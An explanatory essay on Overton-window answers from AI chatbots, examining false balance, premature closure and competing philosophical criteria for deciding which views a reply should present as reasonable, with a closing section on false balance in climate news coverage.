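# Overton-window answers, false balance and who decides which views are reasonable

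## Answers that present a range of reasonable views

An Overton-window answer is a reply in which an AI system sets out all the reasonable answers to a contested question instead of choosing one. The AI systems are language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually apply preference training, in which people rate the model's replies and the developers adjust it to produce more of the kind rated highly. The resulting chatbot will respond to almost anything, including questions on which informed people disagree.

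A reply that offers "the reasonable views" needs a line between the views it presents as reasonable and those it leaves out or presents as mistaken. Most of the argument about Overton-window answers is about where that line should be and who should draw it.

### One question, three replies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should expand its car-free streets. Cities are arguing about this now. In *Should Lower Manhattan become NYC's first car-free neighborhood?*, Khalifeh (2026) reported that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had released a five-year street plan with a "pedestrian priority district" where the city would ban cars from most roads. The Financial District, where pedestrians crowd narrow pavements, is a leading candidate.

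The chatbot could say that the city should give the space to pedestrians because they need it more than drivers do. That reply is defensible, and some users want an opinion. But it presents one side of a dispute as if it were the answer, and the chatbot may give the same side to everyone who asks.

It could also refuse, on the ground that the question is political. The user then learns nothing about car-free streets.

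A reply could instead set out the positions people hold and their reasons. CityNews' *Should Toronto consider expanding pedestrian-only zones?* (2026) reports that Toronto councillors voted for more pedestrian-only streets, citing strong public demand, while a Montreal councillor with experience of such streets advised them to go slowly and win over residents and shops first. Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington still divided on carless Kirkwood, residents share accessibility concerns* (2026) quotes a resident of Bloomington, Indiana, who argued that closing the main street would shut out disabled people, and a business owner who thought the closure premature until the city had put in toilets, shade and electricity. A reply based on these reports would offer at least three positions: expand broadly, expand gradually or with exemptions, and keep the streets open to traffic. It could add facts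 relevant to all of them, such as the cost of Toronto's pilot on Church Street, which rose from a budgeted $150,000 to about $500,000 because of policing and security.

The third reply is longer and lets the user choose between views. Writing it still requires choosing which views to include. It leaves out, for example, the belief that car-free streets are a cover for confining people to their own districts, even if some residents hold it.

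### Where the Overton window comes from

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s, according to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on laws can influence policy. He arranged the possible policies on an issue along a scale, from the least government interference to the most. He observed that politicians can safely back only a band of neighbouring policies on that scale at any given time. He called this band the "window of political possibilities", and his colleagues named it the Overton window after he died in 2003.

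The Overton window began as fundraising material. Overton's colleague Joseph Lehman recalls in the Mackinac Center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton* that Overton made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window, but the brochure was too expensive to produce. Lehman later demonstrated the principle to the news site Michigan Capitol Confidential with a legal pad numbered from 0 to 100 and a piece of plastic that showed only the numbers from 30 to 60. Anyone who wanted a 20 per cent tax rate, which was outside that range, would first have to move the window.

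Overton's window sorted policies by their risk to a politician's career, not by merit. Lehman (2009) describes the options inside it as relatively safe for politicians and those outside as relatively risky. Russell (2006), in the centre's first article on the subject for general readers, writes that a policy outside the window may be "more optimal in terms of sound policy" and still fail. His example is Michigan, where no politician in the 1980s could seriously contemplate charter schools, but some years later politicians could support them without losing votes. Voters had changed their minds, but that doesn't show whether charter schools are a good idea.

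Voters can also change their minds for bad reasons. The Mackinac Center acknowledges on its explanatory page that lies and honest mistakes move the window as easily as facts do. Its example is the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which helped build support for the war. So the original concept describes what politicians could safely support, not what is true or right. The center coined it to show how a think tank like itself could shift the window in the direction it preferred.

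### The definitions used in AI research

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, brought the term into AI research, with a footnote explaining that they were generalising the political concept. They consider a question *x* and the possible answers *y* to it, and build up their definition in five steps:

1. A *correct answer* is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or one that the overwhelming majority of people would accept whatever their background.
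2. A *reasonable answer* is one that "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" supports, or one that large parts of the population would accept. Developers may add restrictions from above, for instance on grounds of safety.
3. The *Overton window* of the question is the set of all its reasonable answers. If *R* stands for all the pairings of a question with a reasonable answer to it, then W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.
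4. A set of answers is *Overton-pluralistic* if it contains every answer in the window. A single reply qualifies if it combines the whole set.
5. A *model* M is Overton-pluralistic if its output for each question is the window itself: M(x) = W(x).

The Overton window now applies to a particular question, which need not be about policy, and views fall within it if they are reasonable, rather than if they are electorally safe. Part of the original meaning survives because the "or" in the second definition lets a view qualify through either evidence or the number of people who hold it, and these criteria can conflict.

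The equation in the last step requires an answer to include every view in the reference set and no others. In the car-free streets example, if W(x) contains the three positions above, a reply that mentions only the two kinds of expansion leaves out a reasonable view. Its *coverage*, the share of the views in the reference set that the answer represents, is two thirds. A reply that gives all three positions and adds the theory about confinement has full coverage, but only three of its four views belong to the reference set, so its *validity*, the share of its views that belong, is three quarters. A reply satisfies M(x) = W(x) only if it scores 1 on both measures.

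Sorensen and colleagues want models to present the range of reasonable answers to a question, because a model that picks one may do so arbitrarily or with a bias. They cite earlier findings that language models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice sways users. They argue that seeing several judgements together would encourage users to deliberate.

Other researchers use the same phrase differently. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models to produce multi-perspective answers. They cite Sorensen and colleagues for the idea but define the window, W(t), as the perspectives "considered socially acceptable" at time *t*, which is close to the political sense. Under that definition, the belief in Iraqi weapons would arguably have belonged in an American answer in early 2003. *POW* (2025)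 uses the term for the range of political positions that a model will argue for on request. A model could have a very wide window in this sense and still give a one-sided reply to an ordinary question.

### Two other ways for a model to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues call a system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives. The Overton-window answer is one of three ways they describe of doing this, along with steerable and distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

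A *steerable* model adopts a perspective that somebody specifies. A user might tell it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and the test is whether the reply follows that priority faithfully and coherently. Such a reply is one-sided by design, so it would fail as an Overton-window answer. Even with steering, developers still have to decide which perspectives a user may ask for. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as a possible exclusion, and they consider the difficulty similar to that of deciding which answers are reasonable.

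A *distributional* model is as likely to give a particular answer as a member of some chosen population would be. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a city in which 50 per cent of people want broad expansion, 30 per cent want expansion with exemptions and 20 per cent want to keep current access. If asked the question a hundred times, a distributional model would give the first answer about fifty times, the second about thirty and the third about twenty. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but much less useful to a person who asks once, because each reply might contain only one view.

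A Paris referendum on pedestrian streets shows why a view's share of opinion is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the window. Reuters' *Paris residents vote in favour of making 500 more streets pedestrian* (2025) reports that 65.96 per cent voted in favour and 34.04 per cent against, on a turnout of 4.06 per cent. Anyone building a distributional model has to decide whose opinions it should match, because the "yes" votes came from fewer than 3 per cent of the electorate. An Overton-window answer would include both positions whether the result had been 66 to 34 or the reverse, because both had substantial support among those who voted.

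The aims can also conflict, and preference training appears to favour one of them. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after such training with survey answers from people in several countries. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance between the model's spread of answers and that of American respondents grew from 0.37 to 0.53, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The distance grew for nearly all the models they tested. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to versions of the smallest Llama 2 and had GPT-4 sort five replies to each question into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The model mostly took one side before preference training and gave "both" far more often afterwards. After training, its five replies to a question also tended to agree.

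Lake and colleagues interpret this as a loss of distributional pluralism and a gain in Overton pluralism. The models are old and small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. The interpretation also has a problem, because a label of "both" shows that a reply presented two sides, which is an improvement only if both sides were reasonable.

### False balance and premature closure

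Sorensen and colleagues warn that their own proposal may lead models to contribute to "bothsidesism", or false balance, if developers do not define the window properly. A model can satisfy the formal definition, M(x) = W(x), exactly and still mislead people if W(x) contains an answer that should not be there. The definition also does not account for how strongly the evidence supports each answer, since an answer is either in the set or out of it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models give the level of support or certainty for each answer, though they add that the language models of the time were bad at this.

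*False balance* means presenting two claims as comparably credible when the evidence strongly favours one. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes the two claims, in science, as an established finding and its fringe rejection. One of the questions that Lake and colleagues used asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A reply that argues for and against at equal length and in the same respectful tone, then invites the user to decide, commits this error and would also be labelled "both". A reply can mention that some people believe there were dinosaurs on the Ark without creating false balance, as long as it also makes clear that dinosaurs other than birds died out tens of millions of years before humans existed.

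*Premature closure* is the opposite error, in which a reply presents an open question as settled. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) check models' replies against the views of survey participants. On a question about carbon emissions, OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority view, which favoured regulation, and left out the minority view that emissions policy should be balanced against the economy. Evidence has settled that carbon emissions warm the climate, and a reply should say so without presenting an opposing view. But how strictly a government should regulate them depends partly on what costs people will accept and who should bear them, and the minority had a case on that question.

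## What could make a view reasonable

A reply that states global warming as a fact and then presents several views on regulation depends on a judgement about what makes a view reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it.

Teachers faced this problem long before chatbots did, because they must decide which questions to present to a class as open. Philosophers of education have argued about it since at least the early 1970s, and most of the rival criteria come from them. They distinguish *directive* teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from *non-directive* teaching, which aims to help pupils understand the claim without persuading them either way. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) takes this distinction from the philosopher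 Michael Hand, whose 2008 paper is the subject of much of the later debate. An Overton-window answer resembles non-directive teaching, while a plain statement that the earth is round is directive.

### Two tests joined by "or"

The two tests give opposite results for the claim that vaccines cause autism. In 1998 the *Lancet* published a paper on twelve children in which Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors suggested a possible link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. Other researchers have looked for the link in far larger groups. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and reported in 2019 that those who had the vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who hadn't. The claim is therefore outside the window by the test of evidence.

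The claim that vaccines cause autism probably passes the test of agreement. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 13 per cent of American adults said that vaccines cause autism and 51 per cent were unsure. Sorensen and colleagues do not specify how large a significant swath has to be, but 13 per cent of American adults is more than 30 million people. The claim would then count as reasonable, because it only has to pass one of the two tests.

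Sorensen and colleagues could reply that they introduce the window for questions with no single established correct answer, and that the vaccine question has one. They probably intended this condition, but their formal definition of W(x) does not include it. A developer could add a restriction, such as one based on safety, to remove the vaccine claim, but Sorensen and colleagues give no rule for when evidence should override agreement. One method they suggest for finding a window in practice is to survey a population for its answers, then poll again and keep the answers that reach a minimum level of support, or filter them in some other way. A developer who relied on the polling would probably keep the vaccine claim unless the minimum was above 13 per cent.

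Requiring a reasonable view to be both well supported and widely held, rather than just one of these, would exclude popular claims that lack good support. It would also exclude well-supported views that few people have heard of, and popular moral views that evidence can neither support nor refute. Requiring both therefore reduces the risk of false balance but increases the risk of dismissing views too early. A better definition would have to specify which test suits which question, and perhaps use a different test altogether.

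### How many people hold it

In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed that an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Philosophers call this the behavioural criterion. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, notes that the criterion treats controversy as a social fact that can occur in any field of knowledge. Its main attraction is that people can apply it without knowing the right answer. A company can count opinions without claiming authority over medicine or ethics, and users who suspect it of bias can check the count.

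Aldridge (2026), in *Reading Task*, a guide for students, explains Hand's objection that the criterion "lets in too much". Some people believe that the earth is flat, but no sensible school presents its shape as an open question. Bertucio mentions a worse case, a 2014 assignment in which eighth-grade pupils in California had to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain. The behavioural criterion would permit this assignment, because some people deny the Holocaust. Robert Dearden, another philosopher of education, warned in 1981 that teaching every disputed matter as open would encourage pupils to confuse what is true with what some group thinks is true. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, quote his prediction of "epidemic relativism".

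A developer could require a view to have more than a handful of believers before counting it as reasonable. A threshold of 5 per cent might exclude the flat earth, but it would keep the vaccine claim. Raising the threshold to 15 per cent would exclude the vaccine claim, but it might well also exclude the view that eating meat is wrong, which has serious arguments behind it. The number of people who hold that view is estimated here from the number of vegetarians, which may be only a rough guide.

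Judging views by their popularity can also leave out too much. Hand points out that some questions cause little dispute only because they are remote from most people's concerns, and that it would still be bizarre to teach them as settled. The abolition of slavery is a more serious case. In the 1844 US presidential election, the antislavery Liberty Party won about 2.3 per cent of the vote. Some opponents of slavery voted for other parties, but an answer that year listing only the views with at least 5 per cent electoral support would have left abolition out.

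Such a window would also have left out the opinions of enslaved people, who could not vote. They made up more than half of South Carolina's population, and a survey that included them would surely have found substantial support for ending slavery. Which views fall inside the window therefore depends on whose opinions the surveyor counts, and a slaveholding society has already excluded the people most affected.

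The example of abolition shows that low support does not make a view unreasonable. But most views with 2 per cent support are not like abolition, and many are wrong, so the example gives a developer no reason to include a view just because it is unpopular.

### What the evidence supports

For an empirical question, one that evidence can in principle answer, the obvious alternative to counting believers is to look at the evidence. This would exclude the vaccine claim no matter how many people believe it, and include a neglected hypothesis supported by good data. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy*, a review of a book by Jonathan Zimmerman and Emily Robertson, makes a similar distinction between topics on which only the public disagrees and topics on which experts disagree too. It puts evolution and global warming in the first group, because expert opinion on them is largely settled.

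Whether a view is reasonable depends on all the evidence available at the time. Wakefield's paper, taken alone, might have passed as "suggestive, but inconclusive" in 1998, and someone could still quote it today as if no later evidence existed. A contributor to AskPhilosophers argues that Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer, was reasonable to put the earth at the centre of the universe given what he knew, but that it would be utterly unreasonable for anyone to think so now. On this account, "reasonable" describes how someone holds a view, and holding the same view can become reasonable or unreasonable as evidence accumulates.

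Few people can weigh all the evidence themselves, and a developer with millions of possible questions can't. Anders and Shudak would therefore defer to authority. Under their "theoretic" criterion, an issue is controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree on it. Tillson uses the example of Darwin to defend a similar view. Evolution by natural selection may have counted as knowledge while biologists were still divided over it, but a schoolteacher, who mostly relies on what experts report, would have had no good way to tell. Waiting for expert consensus means that a correct view will sometimes be presented as only one possibility for a while, but that seems tolerable.

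Evidence alone cannot answer a value question, a question about what is good, right or worth its drawbacks. Researchers can study whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict innocent people. Their findings matter to the debate on capital punishment, but they don't settle whether a state may kill someone who has killed. Similarly, a planter and an abolitionist might have agreed on every fact about the work, deaths and profits on a plantation and still disagreed about whether one person may own another.

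Experts are also not always independent of the society that trains them. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright classified the tendency of enslaved people to run away as a disease. A model that relied on the medical authorities of the slaveholding South might have repeated their prejudice as science.

### Whether reason allows both sides

Dearden proposed a test that would cover both facts and values. A matter is controversial if "contrary views can be held on it without those views being contrary to ...". Under this test, the *epistemic criterion*, each side must have a rationally defensible case, but neither has to prove its view. Disagreement alone is not enough. The test covers values because people can give better and worse reasons for a moral position.

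Hand's argument for it begins with the purpose of education, which he takes to be giving students the ability and inclination to think and act rationally. A teacher should therefore present the evidence for a claim and encourage students to accept it only if the evidence is good enough. If the teacher stays neutral wherever people disagree, students will learn that they are entitled to believe something because people agree on it, rather than because of evidence or argument. The same worry applies to a chatbot that answers every disputed question with "some people think this and others think that".

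Using the criterion can mean treating a question as settled when many people consider it open. In an earlier paper (2007), Hand asked whether schools should teach the morality of homosexuality as controversial. He examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible and concluded that teachers should encourage the belief that such acts are morally acceptable. Aldridge calls this a bold move in moral philosophy and suggests that a critic could either reject the criterion or look for a defensible argument that Hand missed. Neither response would depend on how many people disagree with Hand.

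Critics have attacked the argument as well as its results. Warnick and Smith (2014), in *The Controversy over Controversies*, doubt that neutrality damages students' rationality, since a teacher who sets a mathematics problem and withholds the answer does not lead the class to think that there is no answer. Tillson agrees, and also disputes Hand's further claim that a teacher who gets students to believe something not known to be true must have used non-rational means, unless the students regard the teacher as an authority on it. Tillson replies that if a view is rationally defensible, the reasons that make it defensible can persuade someone without manipulation.

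Tillson nevertheless keeps the criterion for what he calls momentous claims, those on which being wrong has serious consequences. He imagines a smoker with lung cancer whose doctor knew that smoking caused it but never said so because the smoker hadn't asked. Anyone who knew would have had a duty to tell people. The vaccine claim is momentous because parents act on it and children can catch measles as a result. Presenting it as an open question would be a moral failure as well as a factual one. A chatbot's silence about an obscure point in the history of astronomy would do much less harm.

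A harder problem is who decides what is contrary to reason. David Archard argued in 1998 that sincere and careful people may never agree on whether a reason is good or bad. Hand answered that careful reasoners are not usually confused and have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio finds this hard to believe of abortion, euthanasia or torture, where people disagree about the quality of each other's reasons. Cooling (2014), in *The Epistemic Criterion*, likewise accuses Hand of over-confidence. Hand maintains his position in *Revisited* (2025), where he surveys later objections and rejects the one he examines most closely, which he calls the "value worry".

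Bertucio takes Archard's problem further, using Dearden's own definition of reason. Dearden defined it as the public knowledge, standards of criticism and methods of checking that people have developed by a given date, so questions about the far side of the moon could be open in one century and closed in the next. This works well for astronomy, but Bertucio argues that for moral questions it equates reason with the dominant thinking of a society. The epistemic criterion would then become the popularity test it was meant to replace, and in a slaveholding society the abolitionist's view might be the one contrary to reason.

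The objection is a good one, but it goes too far, because people can use a majority's own standards of criticism against it. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, confronted an American audience with the principles of the Declaration of Independence, which they were there to celebrate. His listeners could follow his argument by applying a principle they already accepted to people they had excluded from it, without any future theory of ethics. A developer who used Dearden's criterion honestly in 1852 could have included abolition because of that argument, though a slaveholding developer might not have done so.

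### Endorsing a view without closing the question

The epistemic criterion gives only a yes or a no, even though the reasons for a view can be stronger or weaker. Warnick and Smith therefore propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, then invites the class to consider how that might be mistaken. A chatbot following this approach would set out several views and say which has the best support, much as Sorensen and colleagues suggest.

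Tillson worries that sustained advocacy would still press the teacher's opinion on students. Teachers can do this unintentionally through small signals, he notes, such as a nod, a raised eyebrow, a "that's right" to one pupil and a challenge to another, or saying "we believe" where "I believe" would be accurate. He therefore criticises Hand for defining directive teaching by intention, since two teachers could then act identically while only one of them did wrong. His point applies more strongly to language models, because a model's intention, if it has one, is hard to inspect, while anyone can compare the adjectives it uses for each side.

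### What public values settle

One alternative to asking whether a moral view is defensible is the *political criterion*, under which a moral question is open when the public values of a liberal democratic state, such as its commitment to basic rights and liberties, do not settle it. Under this criterion, a school may teach that racial discrimination is wrong but should stay neutral on whether God wants people to marry.

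The case for the criterion is that citizens who disagree about how to live can still agree on one another's rights. An institution that serves all of them has some justification for endorsing those rights, but much less for endorsing any one religion or way of life. A chatbot with users of every faith seems to be in a similar position.

Hand considers the criterion at length and rejects it, because the line between public and private values exists to limit what the state may force people to do, and teaching is a way of giving advice. In Hand's example, which Aldridge cites, the state should not force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools may reasonably encourage it. The objection also applies to chatbots, which can advise but not compel. However, a chatbot may have more influence than a single teacher, since one company's model can give the same advice to millions of people.

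Public values also change. Anders and Shudak describe how Americans once regarded divorce as plainly wrong because it threatened the family and so the state, then argued about it, and later came to see it as a free choice between adults. Under the political criterion, the question was closed, then open, then closed again with the opposite answer, and no one had to produce a better argument for either change. Hand calls promoting whatever morality a society currently favours "scarcely philosophically respectable".

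A defender can reply that the relevant values are those of liberal democracy, whatever a particular society believes. John Petrovic takes roughly this position. The choice of values decides whether abolishing slavery is acceptable. Abolition is the only acceptable answer if the standard is equality and liberty, but a threat if the standard is the public morality of a state whose laws protect slave property. A developer who adopts the political criterion therefore has to choose between liberal democratic principles and the society's own beliefs. The developer also needs another criterion for empirical questions, because a commitment to equal rights doesn't help decide whether vaccines cause autism.

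### Questions that open and close

Diana Hess, who studies how American schools teach politics, focuses more on how a question's status changes. *Controversies about Controversial Issues in Democratic Education* (Hess, 2004) gives the example of votes for women, a once controversial political issue in the United States that virtually all Americans now agree on. In a later interview with Kappan, an education magazine, she calls a question settled when there is broad agreement that a particular decision is well warranted, and open when it is a live controversy. She calls a shift between the two "tipping".

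For questions of policy, Hess and her co-author Paula McAvoy favour a criterion they call *politically authentic*. A question is open if it has traction in public life, for instance on ballots or in courts, party platforms or political movements. Bertucio reports that they want to prepare students for the debates that will affect them, even when some of the positions are irrational. They treat empirical questions differently, and do not think a political party's resistance reopens the question of whether the climate is warming.

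This has some merit. A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure wants to know what both campaigns argue, and an answer that left out one campaign because its arguments were poor would be a bad guide to the election. But traction measures political strength, as Joseph Overton's original window did, and political strength includes the ability to keep a subject off the agenda. Between 1836 and 1844, the US House of Representatives had rules to set aside antislavery petitions without considering them. Abolitionists had a movement by then, as the petitions showed, so Hess and McAvoy's criterion would arguably have included their view. It would have excluded that view a century earlier, when slavery was just as wrong.

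People also disagree about whether a question has tipped, and their own opinions affect their judgment. Hess found a teacher, a member of Amnesty International, who thought the death penalty question had one right answer and taught it as an example of how far the United States was out of step with the world. Hess calls this approach *denial*, because the teacher denies that the issue is controversial. Other teachers admitted that an issue was controversial but promoted one side (*privilege*), or left the issue out because they felt too strongly to teach it fairly (*avoidance*). Others tried to present the best case for each position (*balance*).

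One of the teachers who privileged a side was an anti-sweatshop activist. He gave his class an article by the clothing company Gap about its labour practices, but acknowledged to Hess that this was only a token gesture towards balance. Gap's view could count as represented if we measured only coverage. Hess reports a more demanding standard: well-informed advocates of each position, listening to the discussion, would feel that their view had received a fair hearing. This standard is useful for testing how an answer treats views already accepted as reasonable, but it cannot determine which advocates to invite.

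In Hess and McAvoy's later research, several teachers wanted to treat same-sex marriage as a closed question and compared opposition to it with racism. Bertucio observes that opponents of same-sex marriage saw declaring the question closed as just another move in an ongoing conflict. Whichever side is right about marriage, a developer who announces that a question is no longer open may be contributing to that change.

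### Rawls on reasonable people

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the most influential modern account of "reasonable" in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which is about how people who disagree deeply can live together under fair laws. He applies the word first to people, who are reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do.

They also accept what Rawls calls the *burdens of judgment*, the reasons why people who think honestly and carefully may still reach different conclusions:

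- The evidence may be conflicting and hard to assess.
- People may agree on which considerations matter and give them different weights.
- Moral and political concepts are vague, so hard cases require judgement.
- The course of a person's life affects how they assess evidence and weigh values.
- There may be serious moral considerations on both sides.
- No society has room for every value, so it has to select among them.

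A reasonable *doctrine* is a religious, philosophical or moral outlook of the kind reasonable persons hold. Rawls expects it to be fairly coherent, to give some guidance when values conflict, and to belong to a tradition that changes slowly and for what its adherents see as good reasons. He deliberately keeps these conditions loose because he thinks a stricter account might exclude doctrines arbitrarily.

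The burdens of judgment are the best available explanation of why intelligent people still disagree on some questions. A supporter and an opponent of capital punishment may weigh retribution and the risk of a wrongful execution differently without either being ignorant or wicked. In an Overton-window answer, an assistant could use the burdens of judgment to explain to a user what the disagreement is about.

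Rawls's idea of the "reasonable" doesn't settle which factual claims deserve a place, though, because it mainly concerns willingness to cooperate on fair terms rather than accuracy about facts. A flat-earther who respects other people's rights can be reasonable in his sense, and someone who wants to deny the vote to members of another religion is unreasonable even if they are a distinguished geologist. A developer who included everything that reasonable people in this sense believe would therefore include the claim that the earth is flat. Rawls deals with facts elsewhere, in his account of how citizens should justify laws to each other. He expects them to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions, which brings back the question of what makes a scientific conclusion controversial.

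Public reason liberals, who follow Rawls, would have schools teach as true only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them. For example, if some fair-minded and cooperative parents reject the medical evidence on vaccines, a school that needed their agreement could not teach it. Bertucio objects that liberalism is itself one contested set of assumptions and has no special authority over what counts as reasonable. That objection is weaker in the case of slavery, because Rawls counts the rejection of slavery among the settled convictions from which a theory of justice starts, and a slaveholder plainly refuses fair terms to the people he owns.

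### Five cases compared

In the table, "inside" means an answer should present the view as reasonable, and "outside" means it should not. The views are that the earth is flat, that vaccines cause autism, that the state should execute some murderers, that raising the minimum wage costs jobs, and that slavery should end. The last is judged from within a slaveholding society. The verdicts are inferred from each criterion, since its proponents did not consider all five views.

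| Criterion | Flat earth | Vaccines and autism | Capital punishment | Minimum wage and jobs | Abolition of slavery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Outside, unless any dispute is enough | Inside, at a threshold of 13 per cent or lower | Inside | Inside | Outside, if only voters count |
| Evidence | Outside | Outside | No verdict | Inside | No verdict |
| Epistemic criterion | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside, if arguments count for more than dominant opinion |
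| Political criterion | No verdict | No verdict | Inside, unless the right to life forbids it | No verdict | The only answer by liberal values; outside by the society's own |
| Live controversy (Hess) | Outside | Outside | Inside in the United States | Inside | Outside until a movement forms |
| Rawls | No verdict on the claim | No verdict on the claim | Inside | No verdict on the claim | Inside, and the defence of slavery is outside |

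The minimum wage is the easiest case. Economists have found job losses in some studies and little or no loss in others, and much depends on the size of the increase. The view that raising the minimum wage costs jobs is therefore reasonable on the evidence, and it also qualifies by the tests of popularity and live controversy. Evidence alone can't settle whether a rise would be worth some lost jobs.

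The criteria differ most on abolition. Those based on current opinion either exclude it or include it depending on the date and who counts as the public. Protecting the abolitionist's view requires someone with the authority to judge an argument good when most voters think it bad. Hand used that same authority on homosexuality, and the Amnesty member used it on the death penalty. A developer with this authority can include a good minority view despite public opinion, but can also exclude a defensible majority view.

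Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the debate over criteria rests on false assumptions, and takes a pragmatic view instead. The table gives some support to the idea that no single test is enough. Evidence works for empirical questions, where popularity is at most a reason to mention a false belief and correct it. The epistemic criterion works best for value questions, though popularity has a modest use there. If many people hold a moral view, they may well have reasons that a developer has overlooked, and it is worth looking for those reasons before leaving the view out. Developers should still look for reasons when few people hold the view.

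Even this combination requires people to agree on which views are defensible, and Dearden admitted that they might not. He wrote that serious and mature people can disagree about whether a matter is controversial, with one side regarding it as known and the other as open. He wondered whether the outcome would then depend on who had the power to enforce a view, whether people could vote on it, or whether they should call in experts, and if so, experts in what. He didn't answer these questions, though he took some comfort in the thought that people usually agree on which matters are controversial.

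## How false balance misleads readers

Writers can give readers the impression that experts disagree when nearly all of them agree, usually through false balance. Most of what researchers know about its effects comes from studies of news coverage, because reporters were setting scientists against their critics long before chatbots existed.

A 2012 conference paper, *Effect of falsely balanced media coverage of the autism-vaccine controversy*, defines false balance as presenting two views equally when one has overwhelming evidence behind it and the other has little or none, while not saying which has the stronger evidence. Without that last condition, any article that quoted a dissenter would count. An article can include a long, sympathetic interview with a mother who blames a vaccine for her son's autism and still cover the minority view fairly if it explains that studies of hundreds of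 thousands of children have found no link.

Equal treatment is accurate when experts really are divided. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion* (Koehler, 2016) describes a panel of economists from leading American universities who were asked whether they agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Of those who answered, 38 per cent agreed, 36 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent were uncertain. An article quoting one economist from each side would describe that panel reasonably well, though it should also mention those who were uncertain.

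Giving equal space to both sides of a value question, such as whether the state may execute a murderer, does not mislead readers about the evidence. A reader who concludes that the question is open has not made a factual mistake.

### Inferring a split from two voices

Most readers can't check the research on vaccines or the climate themselves, so they rely on experts, whose views they mostly learn from the news. Suppose that 97 of 100 climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet and three do not. If a reporter interviews one scientist from each side and gives both 200 words, the article presents an even split.

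Suppose 97 of a hundred scientists hold one view, three hold the opposite view, and a reporter quotes one from each side. If the reporter had picked two of the hundred at random, the chance of getting one from each side would have been 2 × (97/100) × (3/99), or about 6 per cent. With a 50 to 50 split, it would have been 2 × (50/100) × (50/99), or about 51 per cent, which is between eight and nine times as high. A reader who began by thinking the two splits equally likely, and who assumed random selection, should therefore end up about 90 per cent confident that the hundred were evenly divided.

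The reporter did not choose the two people at random, so the reader's arithmetic does not apply. A reporter who always looks for one person from each side will find such a pair whether the split is 97 to 3 or 50 to 50, so seeing the pair should not make the reader any more confident that the split is even. The article has also given each of the three dissenters, on average, about 32 times as much space as each of the other 97.

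People often fail to make this correction. Koehler cites a 1980 experiment in which people watched an interview with a cruel prison guard. Even those who were told that the guard was unusually cruel generalised from him to other guards. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments on a related mistake. People were just as confident in a conclusion when the sources agreeing on it all relied on a single original source as when the sources were independent. In both cases people paid too little attention to how the evidence had reached them.

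### Climate coverage in the American press

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is the best-known evidence that newspapers did this. Boykoff and Boykoff found 3,543 news stories on global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled roughly every sixth story, 636 in all, and coded how each covered the human contribution to warming. The 340 relevant stories divided as follows, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

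| Coverage of the human contribution | Stories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case that people contribute | 20 | 5.88% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on the human contribution | 120 | 35.29% |
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 179 | 52.65% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on doubt | 21 | 6.18% |

Just over half of the relevant stories, or 28 per cent of the whole sample, were balanced. In 1988 and 1989 most coverage emphasised the human contribution. Balanced stories became the norm from 1990, as the issue grew more political and reporters began regularly quoting a small group of sceptics. A 1995 story in the *Washington Post*, for example, quoted an astrophysicist at a forecasting firm who predicted that the greenhouse theory would be seen as the century's biggest scientific gaffe.

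Boykoff and Boykoff attribute false balance more to journalistic habits than to reporters' politics. A reporter on a deadline often can't judge whether a scientific claim is true, and quoting the other side is easier than finding out. This gives anyone who dislikes a scientific finding a reason to supply an opposing source. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate policy proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists and training them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. They intended to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

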